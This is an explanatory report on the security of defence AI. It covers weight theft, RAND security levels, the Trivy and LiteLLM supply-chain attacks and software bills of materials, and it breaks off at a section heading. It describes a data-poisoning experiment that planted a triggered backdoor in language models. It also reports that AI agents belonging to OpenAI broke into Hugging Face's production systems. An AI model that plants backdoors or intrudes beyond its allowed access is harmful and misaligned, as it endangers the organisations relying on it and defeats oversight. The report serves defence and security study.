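# Securing the infrastructure of defence AI: supply-chain risk, bills of materials, hardware-held keys and access control

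## What defence AI runs on and who attacks it

Armed forces use AI models for work that ranges from filling in travel forms to analysing intelligence. Many of these are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in answer to written requests. Private companies train them for a general market, and defence ministries buy access. Such a model is a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, which it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The model's *pipeline* is the chain of steps and tools that turns data and code into a trained, tested and deployed model. Most of the pipeline belongs to other organisations, so a ministry that wants to protect its AI has to consider the security of things it has bought, rented or downloaded.

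### From training data to daily use

Vendors scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. For that reason, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) noted in *Securing AI Model Weights*, they have less exclusive control over the data than over the finished weights. Training then runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, in the vendor's own data centres or a cloud company's. *Fine-tuning* follows, a shorter round of training on narrower material that fits the model to a particular job. The vendor, a contractor or the ministry itself may do this. Government data can enter the weights for the first time at this stage, and because models can memorise what they train on, the tuned copy may be as sensitive as the documents used to tune it.

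The finished weights go into storage. Servers then load them into memory and answer queries from users and other programs, which is called *model serving* or inference. Later updates include new weights from the vendor, new versions of the serving software and further fine-tuning. Each update is another delivery from a supplier, and if the system is on a classified network, somebody has to carry the update across the boundary from an ordinary network.

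Typically, the vendor owns the base weights and licenses them, while a cloud provider owns the servers and employs the people who maintain them. An integrator, a firm that assembles other companies' products into a working system, connects the model to military databases and applications. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached classified networks inside the Maven toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The ministry owns its data and bears the consequences if something goes wrong.

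The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) authorises cloud services for the US military. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) gives the example of a company that runs its software on a second company's servers in a third company's data centre. The guide's requirements apply to all three, and the company holding the government contract is responsible for the other two. DISA approves specific services, never whole companies, and if an underlying service loses its approval, the service built on top may lose its own. After DISA approves a service, an official on the military side must still accept the risk to the particular information that the mission will put there.

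### Where the models run in late 2026

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has adopted commercial AI quickly. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). According to the War Department's May 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the platform drew over 1.3 million users in its first five months, and they set up hundreds of thousands of *agents*, programs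 in which a model carries out tasks in several steps.

Under the May agreements, eight companies will deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some sell proprietary models, some supply openly published ones, and some mainly provide infrastructure. Anthropic is missing because of a dispute with the Pentagon. However, Breaking Defense reported that some companies were still settling contract details, and the announcements gave no dates for when the models would be available.

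GenAI.mil handles unclassified material, and the May agreements cover secret and more sensitive networks. The Pentagon marks that difference with *impact levels*, which grade how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be and how much harm its loss or corruption could do. DISA describes four levels.

| Impact level | Data permitted | Who may share the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information whose disclosure would do limited harm | Any customer of the provider, over the internet |
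| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard, and mission data, including data that directly supports military operations | Mainly US government bodies and the contractors supporting them |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors operating systems for them |
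| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Federal agencies and approved defence contractors, over secret networks and on infrastructure separate from the provider's other services |

All three models on GenAI.mil run at Level 5. The May agreements name Levels 6 and 7, but Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guide covers classifications only up to SECRET and sets no requirements for Level 7.

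An impact level grades data and the place that holds it, not the model. Some of the protection also depends on the customer. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* makes its Level 5 approval conditional on customers using Assured Workloads, a product they have to configure.

### A one-terabyte model

To compare protections, suppose a defence ministry licenses a model from a vendor. The model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, so the file is one terabyte. That size is realistic, since RAND already put the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. The ministry runs the model on government data in a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that the cloud provider reserves for secret work.

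Copies of the model exist in several places. The vendor keeps a master copy on its network, and probably backups. The classified region has one copy in storage and another in the memory of the chips that run the model, usually split across several chips. If the ministry fine-tunes the model, there is also a tuned version.

Stealing a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. RAND's researchers considered the amount of data an advantage for the defender, because a large copy is easier to notice or block. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive that anyone can buy.

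### Theft, alteration and loss of service

An attacker can do three different kinds of harm to this model, and a protection against one may be useless against another.

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the full result of the training run while paying almost none of its cost. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model and study it for weaknesses without restrictions or monitoring.

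Alteration changes what a model does without removing the model. An attacker who can write to the model file, or to the data used for fine-tuning, might plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until a particular input appears and then give the answer the attacker wants. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, argues that commercial pressure alone will not produce enough security, because backdoors that a foreign state plants for use in wartime do not reduce the vendor's profits in peacetime.

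An attack on the cloud region, a deleted key or a supplier's withdrawal can each leave a unit without a tool it relies on, even if nobody gains access to the model's weights. Impact levels give limited assurance of availability. DISA's security baselines call for moderate confidentiality and integrity at Levels 2 and 4 and high at Levels 5 and 6, but each mission owner has to check a service's availability rating and write any further requirement into the contract.

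A developer can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, the developer sends the model large numbers of queries and trains another model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. Encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation. In the one-terabyte example, outsiders cannot send queries into the classified region, but they could query the same model through the vendor's public service if the vendor offers it there.

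### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Most of the technical protections for weights rest on a few cryptographic ideas.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method reduces the one-terabyte model to 32 bytes, and changing a single weight produces a different hash. Users can therefore detect a changed file by comparing its hash with the recorded one, unless the attacker has replaced the recorded hash as well.

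A *digital signature* deals with that weakness. The vendor computes it from the file's hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the vendor approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the model already had a backdoor when the vendor signed it, the signature will still be valid.

*Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret string of bits, can read it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the ministry can concentrate on guarding that instead of a terabyte of data, but if it loses the key, it also loses the model.

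Encryption *at rest* protects a stored file from someone who steals the disk or copies a backup, but not from someone who can get the system to decrypt it in the normal way.

Encryption *in transit* protects data crossing a network, for instance when the vendor delivers new weights. An eavesdropper who intercepts the data gets only a scrambled version, but the machines at both ends hold the readable one.

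Encryption *in use* is the difficult case because a chip has to calculate with the actual numbers. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore sit readable in memory, where an administrator or an intruder with the same powers may be able to copy them. *Confidential computing* refers to processor features that prevent the rest of the machine from accessing that memory. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though RAND still judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

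### The attackers

Much of the discussion of AI security now uses vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and compiled 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, listening to the electromagnetic emissions of equipment, and armed break-in. The researchers found evidence that most of the 38 had been used in real attacks.

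Three of the vectors form the category of supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers. The three routes are services and equipment, outside code, and vendors with access to information. The one-terabyte model is exposed to all three because the ministry rents its servers, runs software that others wrote and gives an integrator access to its systems. RAND lists deliberate tampering with the machine-learning supply chain separately, among the attacks specific to AI.

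The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and scored how feasible each vector was for each class against an average technology company with basic protections. Eight of the vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. From these classes come the five *security levels*, each named for the attackers it should stop:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
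- SL2 can likely stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack without a particular target. It leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year.
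- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A defence ministry with secrets that a rival state would make a top-priority target needs SL5, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

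The report has two limits that matter for defence use. It covers only theft, not the model's integrity and availability or the poisoning of training data, so a system that meets SL4 may still be running an altered model. It also covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind the models, with 44 attack vectors. Such knowledge can leak in a short conversation, so it is harder to protect than a terabyte file.

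Public evidence of how often such attacks happen is thin, and RAND's researchers warned that most advanced state operations never come to light. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, testified that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said years of counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people inside American firms.

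The best-documented recent case involves an insider. In separate written testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith cited Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding was setting up a company in China without Google's knowledge and took more than 2,000 pages of its confidential material on AI. Because he took documents, not model weights, the case is better evidence of what a trusted employee can steal than of any state's ability to steal a frontier model.

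A thief who copies the vendor's master file also has the ministry's base model, however well guarded the classified region is. An intruder who alters that file before delivery can tamper with the ministry's model without entering the region. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, still a proposal when Vincent described it in October 2026, would require AI contractors with defence deals of $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and to report any theft of them within 72 hours of discovery.

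## How supply-chain attacks reach AI systems

The vendor's master copy is only one of the places where an outsider can get at the ministry's model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists others in guidance it published jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and updated in March 2026. The guidance divides an AI supply chain into six components, which the table below applies to the one-terabyte model.

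| Component | What the ministry relies on | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor's training text, and documents for fine-tuning | Someone plants documents that teach the model to misbehave when it meets a trigger |
| Models | The licensed weights, and any open models that engineers download to use beside them | An engineer downloads an impostor's file instead of the real model |
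| Software | The serving program and the many packages it needs | An attacker publishes a malicious update under a trusted name |
| Infrastructure | The cloud region, and the systems that build and test software | A thief copies stored files with a stolen cloud key |
| Hardware | AI chips and their firmware, the built-in software that controls them | A chip arrives with altered firmware |
| Third-party services | The integrator, and websites that host models and data | An intruder breaks into the service and finds customers' data or credentials |

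The agencies say most about data and models, where AI differs most from other software. They cover infrastructure and hardware together in a few paragraphs, mostly recommending the same precautions as for any other computer system. Real attacks tend to cross from one component to another, as the largest case of 2026 did.

### Training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or changes training documents so that the finished model performs badly or contains a backdoor. The attacker may not have to break into any system, because it could be enough to publish poisoned pages and wait for a vendor to scrape them.

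In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment suggesting that attackers do not need to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it, so large models may not be safer than small ones just because they train on more data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a string of random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

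The backdoor worked in models of all four sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on more than twenty times as much data, about 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. An attacker who needed to poison even 0.1% of that data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

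Nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant up to the size of a model like the ministry's, which has about 77 times as many parameters as the largest one in the experiment. Gibberish is also easy to teach a model and easy for users to notice. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code, or leave certain vehicles out of an intelligence summary, might need many more documents, and it would have to survive the further training that vendors do before release. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the vendor's selection and filtering.

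Fine-tuning data comes from a smaller number of known sources, so an outsider has fewer chances to add to it, but a contractor or employee who prepares the documents could do so directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends storing outside data on an isolated system and testing it there before using it for training. A valid signature on a dataset, as on a model, does not rule out tampering before it was signed. The centre's guidance says attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no victim and describes no incident, so the experiment remains more useful evidence.

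### Models

A ministry that licenses its main model from a large vendor will probably still use openly published ones, for instance to search documents or transcribe speech. Engineers usually get these from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository there recorded about 244,000 downloads.

The 244,000 downloads made the repository look popular, but they are a poor measure of how many organisations it harmed. A download counter records requests for files, so a build system that fetches a new copy of a model every night adds to the count each time. An attacker can also inflate the count with a script that downloads the same repository thousands of times, and has good reason to do so because users take a high count as a sign that a model is trustworthy. Even a real user's download does not show that anyone opened the file. The count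 can also understate the number of victims, since a company may download a model once and then share it internally.

An impostor can do harm in two ways. Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so they can deliver ordinary malware. Others contain only weights, which someone has altered. The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes alterations that make the whole model worse, alterations that bias it on particular subjects, and backdoors. All three are hard to find by inspecting the file. The agencies advise organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before adding it. For a defence ministry, a register is more practical than telling engineers to be careful, because the network can block every model that is not on it.

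### Software: from Trivy to LiteLLM

Modern programs consist largely of other people's code. A *dependency* is a piece of software that another piece needs in order to run, and a *transitive dependency* is a dependency of a dependency. Users often don't know they have installed transitive dependencies. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP exploited this on a large scale, starting with a security tool.

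Trivy is an open-source scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In late February attackers exploited a configuration mistake in the system that automatically builds Trivy and took a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and *rotated* its credentials, which means replacing them and cancelling the old ones. But the team missed some. The old credentials also did not all stop working at the same moment, according to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), so the attackers may have used an account they still controlled to read the replacements.

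On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4. They also tampered with an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to their own code. Whoever controls a project can change which code a version label points to, so organisations that had deliberately chosen an old, trusted version received the attackers' code without changing anything. The malicious code collected credentials from the machine and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

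The next link in the chain is LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets applications query models from many companies through a single interface, so it often runs on machines that hold the access keys for all of them. Its build system used Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed what followed on three weaknesses in their own build process. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing new releases of LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them to scan.

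On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The attackers appear to have uploaded both directly to PyPI, because LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public source repository. Reviewing the code in that repository before installing the package would therefore not have revealed the attack.

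Both releases searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, including keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and sent them to addresses the attackers controlled. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

A bug in the malicious code exposed the attack. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, was using a code-editor plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. The plug-in pulled in version 1.82.8, which started so many copies of itself that the computer crashed, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

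PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM both attribute the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy. But CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the records that would confirm this, such as those of the build job that ran the altered scanner or the login that used the stolen token. The connection is still very probable, and the main parties accept it.

### How long the releases were available

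LiteLLM's two malicious releases were live "for about 40 minutes", according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and many news reports repeat that figure. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further installations.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the best one, because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine itself. It says the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If the shorter estimates were right, the releases would already have been gone by then. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, whereas all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, it would be a more plausible 780 or so. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads, but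 its count covered only the 46 minutes that it assumed were the whole period.

LiteLLM tells users to be suspicious of any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day. This window covers every version of the timeline, so the exact number matters less for anyone checking their own systems.

An organisation's risk of installing one of the bad releases depended largely on whether its developers had *pinned* the dependency, meaning they had named the exact version they wanted. Without a pin, their tools fetch the newest version the project allows. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, were safe because its builders had pinned the dependencies.

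The attackers had moved the Trivy add-on's version labels, so pinning to a label would not have protected users. Aqua Security now advises users to pin to the full hash of the code, which nobody can redirect.

PyPI also recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that refuses any release less than, say, three days old. It would have blocked both LiteLLM versions, because PyPI quarantined them within hours. However, a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless somebody makes an exception, and it works only if other people install the release first and notice the problem, which is less likely with malware that runs quietly.

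### How many organisations were exposed

Counts of exposed organisations run from just under 2,200 to more than 2,500. They come from security companies that obtained the roughly 434,000 files the attackers had stolen and tried to identify their owners. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations. Hudson Rock matched files to 2,488 corporate domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analyses 2,188 organisations and attributes the gap to how many records contain enough information to identify an owner. This report gives a range because the count depends on how files are matched to organisations.

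None of these figures counts victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, that a match shows whose systems a file came from, not that anyone has used the credentials inside. For example, SOCRadar lists the defence company Thales with a high-confidence rating, so some of the files probably came from its systems, but the rating does not show what happened afterwards. The true number could also be higher than 2,500, because Hudson Rock could attribute only 118,829 of the files, and many of the rest contain working passwords with no clue to their owner. These companies also sell services to worried organisations, so they have some interest in reporting large numbers.

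Calling this the LiteLLM breach is also misleading. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95%) already appear in the stolen files before the LiteLLM releases came out on 24 March. They must have lost their data at the earlier stage, most likely through Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appear on 24 March, compared with 119,000 downloads of the releases. The stolen files are incomplete, so 103 is certainly an undercount of the organisations affected by the LiteLLM releases. Still, downloads can far outnumber identifiable victims, and the same may be true of the 244,000 downloads of the fake OpenAI repository.

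A few organisations have confirmed that the campaign affected them. The security company Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy stage to get into its code repositories and publish malicious software. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably go on using the stolen credentials long after the original attack, The Hacker News reported. Removing the malicious package does not revoke a key that has already been copied, so an organisation has to rotate every credential that the affected machine could read. Aqua's experience in March shows how easy it is to miss one.

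A similar attack would probably do less damage inside the ministry's classified region, because malware there cannot send credentials to a website if the region has no internet connection. The networks where the vendor trains the model and the integrator writes its software are more vulnerable because both need the internet for everyday work. An attacker who stole a key there might be able to reach the vendor's master copy. With an SBOM, a machine-readable list of a program's components, the ministry could at least check whether a delivery contains the affected package.

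### Infrastructure and hardware

The best-documented government victim of the Trivy attack is the European Commission, which lost control of an Amazon Web Services cloud account. The Commission had received the altered scanner through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to the account and began to explore it. They created a new access key for an existing user to make detection harder. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March and secured the key the next day.

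By then the intruders had taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed. The data came from up to 71 clients of the service that hosts the EU's public websites and included names, email addresses and some email content. Another criminal group published it on 28 March. The stolen key could also have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used it to do so.

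The incident involved a website platform, but AI weights in cloud storage depend on the same kind of key. It is also a useful test of RAND's argument that a large theft is easier to notice. An unusual volume of network traffic helped set off the alerts, but the data still got out. Compressed, the stolen data was less than a tenth of the size of the one-terabyte model, so a thief taking the weights would have had to move much more data before anyone reacted. Whether that would have been enough to stop the theft depends on how quickly the defenders respond and whether anything limits the rate at which data can leave.

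There is much less public evidence about hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that most of the risks are the same as for conventional computers, and it gives no example of an attack on AI hardware. The main difference is that AI chips come with their own firmware and *drivers*, the programs through which an operating system controls a device. Altered firmware could interfere with a model from below the level where the server's security software works. The guidance recommends accepting only firmware and drivers with valid signatures and having each machine check its software at startup. It also advises organisations to manage the hardware over a separate network with its own logins.

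### Third-party services

Hugging Face supplies much of the AI industry, so a break-in there could affect many organisations that have no contract with it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. At that point, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

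The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. This is reassuring for organisations that had downloaded models, but it does not prove that nothing changed. If an intruder altered a popular model on such a site, a user who compared the file with the hash shown beside it might not notice, because the intruder could have replaced both. An organisation that had recorded the hash in its own register before the change would see the difference.

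The investigation also revealed a second kind of dependence on suppliers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions using leading commercial AI models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. It now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. A defence ministry would have to do the same, and it may not be free to choose a Chinese model.

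## Software bills of materials

When news of the malicious LiteLLM releases came out, every organisation that ran Python software had to find out whether it had installed one. A ministry with hundreds of systems from dozens of suppliers cannot easily find out by asking the people responsible for each system, because they often don't know that LiteLLM is in it. With a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each system, the ministry can search all the component lists at once.

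### What the list contains

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the first list of minimum contents for an SBOM in 2021. On 29 July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and 16 other agencies replaced it with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The partners include agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but none from Britain. The document describes what buyers should ask for and what suppliers should provide, but it creates no legal duties.

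The 2021 version had seven data fields, and the new one has 17.

| Purpose | Fields from 2021 | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each component | Name, version, producer (formerly "supplier"), identifiers | Hash value, hash algorithm |
| Show how the component fits in, and on what terms | Dependency relationship | Licence |
| Identify the list itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, version of the list |
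| Show how the author made the list | None | Generation context, tool name, tool version, data format name, data format version |

When an attacker replaces the code behind an existing version label, as happened with the Trivy add-on, the name and version stay the same but the hash changes. The *generation context* records whether the author made the list before, during or after the *build*, the step that assembles the finished program.

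The agencies also now say that an SBOM should cover every component, including transitive dependencies. In 2021 a supplier had to list only top-level dependencies, the ones its own program uses directly. A supplier that leaves a field empty should state whether it doesn't know the information or is withholding it. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential information.

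### An example entry

The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. The example below is a shortened CycloneDX list for an invented program, report-search. The program uses an invented library, agent-kit, which in turn uses LiteLLM.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.5",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
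    "timestamp": "2026-03-24T12:05:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "report-search",
      "bom-ref": "report-search"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "agent-kit",
      "version": "0.9.2",
      "bom-ref": "agent-kit"
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "litellm",
      "version": "1.82.7",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7",
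      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 hexadecimal characters)" }
      ],
      "bom-ref": "litellm"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "report-search", "dependsOn": ["agent-kit"] },
    { "ref": "agent-kit", "dependsOn": ["litellm"] }
  ]
}
```

- `bomFormat` and `specVersion` give the format and its edition, so that other programs can read the file. The `version` directly below them is the version of the list, not of the software.
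- `metadata` gives the time at which the author made the list and the program it describes.
- `components` has one entry per component, with its name and version.
- `purl` is the *package URL*, a standard identifier that combines the registry (here PyPI), the name and the version. Databases use it to look a component up.
- `hashes` holds the component's fingerprint and the method that produced it.
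- `bom-ref` is a label that other parts of the file use to refer to the component.
- `dependencies` records which component needs which. Here, report-search needs agent-kit and agent-kit needs LiteLLM, so LiteLLM is a transitive dependency of report-search.

A list that met the 2026 minimum would also need the producers, licences, author, signature, generation context and tool.

### From the build to the vulnerability database

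The supplier should generate the list during the build, because source files don't specify which versions the program will contain unless the developers have pinned them. In *Detecting supply chain attacks at scale with Deep Search*, Sourcegraph, which sells code-search software, reports that it searched the dependency files of all the projects it indexes and found none that explicitly requested either malicious version of LiteLLM. Some projects, including one of Microsoft's, accepted any version. A list made from those source files would show LiteLLM without a version, while one made during a build on the morning of 24 March could show 1.82.7.

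Next, the supplier signs the list and delivers it, either with the software or through a web address or automated interface. A valid signature does not show that the list is complete. CISA and its partners want a new list for every release, even if only a dependency has changed.

The buyer then compares each package URL with a vulnerability database. This works well only if the URL includes an exact version. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026), a study of SBOMs for 10,000 software projects on GitHub, gives the example of setuptools, a common Python package. A search for version 77.0.3 in OSV, a public database that combines vulnerability reports from several sources, returned two vulnerabilities. The same search without a version returned six, and the user would have to work out which applied.

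The buyer has to repeat the comparison as new reports are added to the database, even though the SBOM for a particular build doesn't change. If a classified network has no internet connection, somebody would have to bring in copies of the database regularly or keep copies of the SBOMs outside, where they might reveal something about the systems.

Many matches do not matter, because a program may contain a library with a flaw but never use the faulty part. The supplier can explain this in a *VEX* statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable note giving the status of one flaw in one product: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The buyer's software can then drop alarms for flaws marked "not affected".

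Such a statement is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) describes malicious code that runs when a program loads any part of LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*, the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that passes queries on to other companies' models. FutureSearch is probably right, since OSV's evidence for 1.82.7 points to a file in the proxy. A supplier whose product includes 1.82.7 but never loads the proxy could therefore have grounds to state "not affected". But a buyer would be unwise to rely on that statement, because the malware could have stolen every password on the machine. Datadog Security Labs advises treating any machine that installed either version as if all its credentials had been exposed.

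### Finding LiteLLM 1.82.7

Suppose the ministry has one SBOM per system and wants to know which systems contain LiteLLM 1.82.7, directly or through another component. It searches the SBOMs for the package URL, then follows the dependency entries upwards from each match to see which program brought LiteLLM in. In practice, it would also search for 1.82.8, because OSV's advisory lists both versions. Five invented systems show the possible results.

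| System | What its SBOM shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | LiteLLM 1.82.7 as a direct dependency | Affected |
| report-search | agent-kit, which needs LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Affected through a transitive dependency |
| Translation service | LiteLLM 1.82.6 | Not affected |
| Travel assistant | LiteLLM, no version | Unknown: check whether the build took place on 24 March |
| Map tool | agent-kit, with nothing listed beneath it | Unknown: ask the supplier what agent-kit contains |

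The map tool's list would have met the 2021 minimum. The travel assistant's problem is also likely to be common. FutureSearch found that 1,671 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM set no limit on its version.

The search takes minutes once the lists are in a database, and the ministry can use the results to decide which machines to isolate and whose credentials to replace first. CISA and its partners expect organisations with SBOMs to respond significantly faster than those without, though they give no measurements. Without the lists, the ministry would have to log in to each system or write to each supplier, as it still would for the last two systems in the table.

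The search also covers only software that has an SBOM. Arnica's *How to check for impacted LiteLLM packages in your SBOM* points out that developers may have installed LiteLLM on their own workstations. Those copies do not appear in any supplier's SBOM. Arnica, which sells SBOM software, recommends also checking every machine, including the caches where installation tools keep old downloads.

Build tools are a larger gap. An SBOM lists the components of the finished program, so it would not normally include a scanner that developers ran during the build. Searching product SBOMs for Trivy 0.69.4 would have missed most of the organisations known to have lost credentials in the March attacks, because they probably lost them through Trivy itself. However, Trivy can also generate SBOMs, and the new fields for the tool's name and version would identify any that a supplier had made with the malicious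 release.

### Before anyone reports the release

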